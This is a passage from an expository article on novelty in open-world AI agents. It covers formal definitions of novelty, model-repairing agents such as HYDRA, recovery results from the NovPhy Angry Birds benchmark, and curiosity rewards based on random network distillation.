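Designing such tests requires a definition of novelty. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, defines it at three levels. A state of the world is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold from every state in the agent's experience. With D as a task-specific measure of difference and E as that experience, the condition for a new state w′ is

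min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ

An observation novelty meets a similar condition for what the sensors report, and an agent novelty is an input that the agent itself treats as new. The three can disagree, which gives names to several familiar situations:

- **Imperceptible novelty:** A raccoon dog walks behind the camera.
- **Faux novelty:** A transmission error scrambles an image of an ordinary scene.
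- **Ignored novelty:** The camera photographs a raccoon dog, and the classifier treats it as a familiar animal.
- **Managed novelty:** Fog arrives, but the classifier still labels the deer correctly.

The last category depends on regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. The framework's opening question was whether a change that doesn't affect performance is a novelty. It is, but the agent can safely ignore it because it doesn't increase regret. In CartPole, for example, Boult and colleagues found that an agent designed for normal gravity balanced the pole just as well across a wide range of other gravity values, although its predictions were wrong. A steady sideways force did reduce its performance, because it changed which way the agent should push.

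*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an environment as made up of space and time, structures such as objects and their categories, processes such as motion, and constraints such as physical laws and other agents' goals. In this account, a novelty is a transformation of one of these elements. For an underwater vehicle, a new species of kelp changes the structures, and a stronger current changes the conditions in the space around the vehicle.

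Boult and colleagues object that any theory that generates novelties from a list of possible transformations must be incomplete, because the list is another closed world. This is a good reason not to treat success on such a list as proof that an agent can handle any novelty. But testers have to generate changes, and a definition that only recognises novelties doesn't supply any. Boult and colleagues' framework is more useful after a test, for working out whether a failure began in the sensors or in the agent.

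Langley also proposed testable hypotheses. One was that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to processes. Another was that global changes would do more damage than local ones, but that agents would recover faster from global changes because these affect more of their experience.

### Repairing a model of the world

Langley lists four parts that an adaptive agent needs: one to perform the task, one to notice unexpected results, one to diagnose their cause and one to repair the agent's knowledge. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent framework with a similar structure. A HYDRA agent plans with an explicit model that, for example, represents gravity separately from the rule for collisions. When its observations diverge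 from the model's predictions, the agent searches for a change to the model that would explain what it observed.

Suppose an agent playing Angry Birds launches a bird that lands half as far away as its model predicted. Either doubled gravity or a launch about 29% slower would explain the distance. The agent can tell which by timing the flight, because doubled gravity would halve the flight time and the slower launch would cut it by 29%. It can then correct the value for gravity or launch speed and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A neural network trained to map screens directly to shots has no separate number for gravity and would usually need many more attempts to adapt.

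The disadvantage is that the designers must include the relevant part in the model. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the possible changes are infinite and that a more detailed model slows planning. They report that HYDRA adapted quickly to certain types of novelty in Angry Birds, Minecraft and a 3D version of CartPole.

Coltrane, which Loyall and colleagues described in 2025, can also change the structure of its model. According to Holder and colleagues, the model is a probabilistic program, and Coltrane looks for the smallest changes to it that account for the new observations. It then searches for better ways to plan with the revised model. Its developers tested it on modified versions of Monopoly and Doom. The programme has also continued to produce research on how to create such modifications, including *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025).

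### How well agents recover

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) measured recovery in Angry Birds. It combined the eight kinds of novelty with five physical tasks, such as making an object roll or fall, in levels designed so that the old solution no longer worked. The study tested 11 agents and 47 people who were not experienced players. The agents played 40 levels after each change, and the people played four.

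People correctly detected 96% of the changes, usually in the first changed level. The best agent at detection, a hand-designed one called Datalab, detected between 27% and 65%, depending on the kind of novelty. The next table compares people with two reinforcement-learning agents, one that kept learning after the change (DQN Adapt) and one that did not (DQN Offline). It gives the share of levels solved in the second half of the changed levels, in per cent:

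| Kind of novelty | People | DQN Adapt | DQN Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95 | 79 | 65 |
| Agents | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| Actions | 78 | 56 | 7 |
| Relations | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactions | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| Environments | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals | 78 | 45 | 7 |
| Events | 76 | 21 | 27 |

Continued learning restored much of the performance for five kinds of novelty. With interactions, DQN Adapt overtook people, but only after playing more levels than they did. It failed completely with relations and environments because it calculated the birds' paths with a fixed program that it couldn't change. In the environment test, the paths were upside down. The object novelty was only a change of colour, which explains why even the agent that didn't learn solved most of those levels.

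These results give Langley's first hypothesis some support, since a change to objects was the easiest. But the complete failures came from a part of the agent that could not adapt, so a different agent might find other changes hardest. Holder and colleagues similarly found no clear way, across the whole programme, to predict how difficult a task would be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent's abilities.

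They also report that good performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents coped because their methods never relied on the detail that changed. Characterizing the novelty did not significantly help agents adapt either. It seems to have helped DCA-SS with combinations of species, but there the type of novelty directly determined how the system should interpret the image. An Angry Birds agent can infer much less about where to aim from a label such as "interaction novelty".

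### Rewarding the unfamiliar

The agents in these tests have to cope with changes that someone else introduces. Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning instead makes an agent seek out unfamiliar situations. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards such as points, but in some games it has to perform a long series of correct moves before it earns any. A curious agent receives an extra reward for novelty:

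total reward = reward from the task + β × novelty of the state

where β sets how much novelty counts. In a small maze, the program can count visits and give a reward of 1/√N for the N-th visit to a square, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting doesn't work for camera images or complex game screens, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

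Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced a substitute for counting in 2018, called random network distillation:

1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It converts every image into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Create a second network, the predictor, and train it to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent sees.
3. Use the squared difference between the two outputs as the novelty reward.
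4. Train the agent on this reward together with the task reward, while the predictor keeps learning.

Suppose the target's output for a familiar corridor is (0.3, −0.8) and the predictor's is (0.3, −0.7). The reward is the squared error, 0.01. For a new room, the target gives (1.1, 0.4) and the predictor gives (0.2, −0.5), so the reward is 1.62. As the agent revisits the room, the predictor improves and the reward shrinks. The same error could serve as an anomaly score, since it is high for images unlike those in the predictor's training data.

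Burda and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very few rewards. Their agent averaged about 8,150 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.

The random target helps with a problem in earlier methods, many of which rewarded an agent for failing to predict the next image. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a "noisy TV", a screen that changes at random. If the screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

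Random network distillation trains a network to predict a target network's output for the image currently on the screen, rather than to predict the next image. After the black screen and the white screen have each appeared a few times, its predictions are accurate for both and the reward disappears.

This protection covers images that appear in an unpredictable order, but not an endless supply of new images. Random static on a grid of just 10 by 10 black or white pixels has about 10^30 possible patterns, so nearly every one the agent sees is new. The reward fades only if the predictor learns to reproduce the target's output for static in general. An agent could therefore still spend its time watching noise unrelated to its task.

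Rare states can also be dangerous. Burda and colleagues saw their agent jump back and forth over a moving skull that kills the player on contact. An agent rarely survives long near such a hazard, so the predictor gets little training data from there and the reward stays high. An underwater vehicle that seeks out unfamiliar currents for the same reason may be lost, whereas a game can restart after each death.
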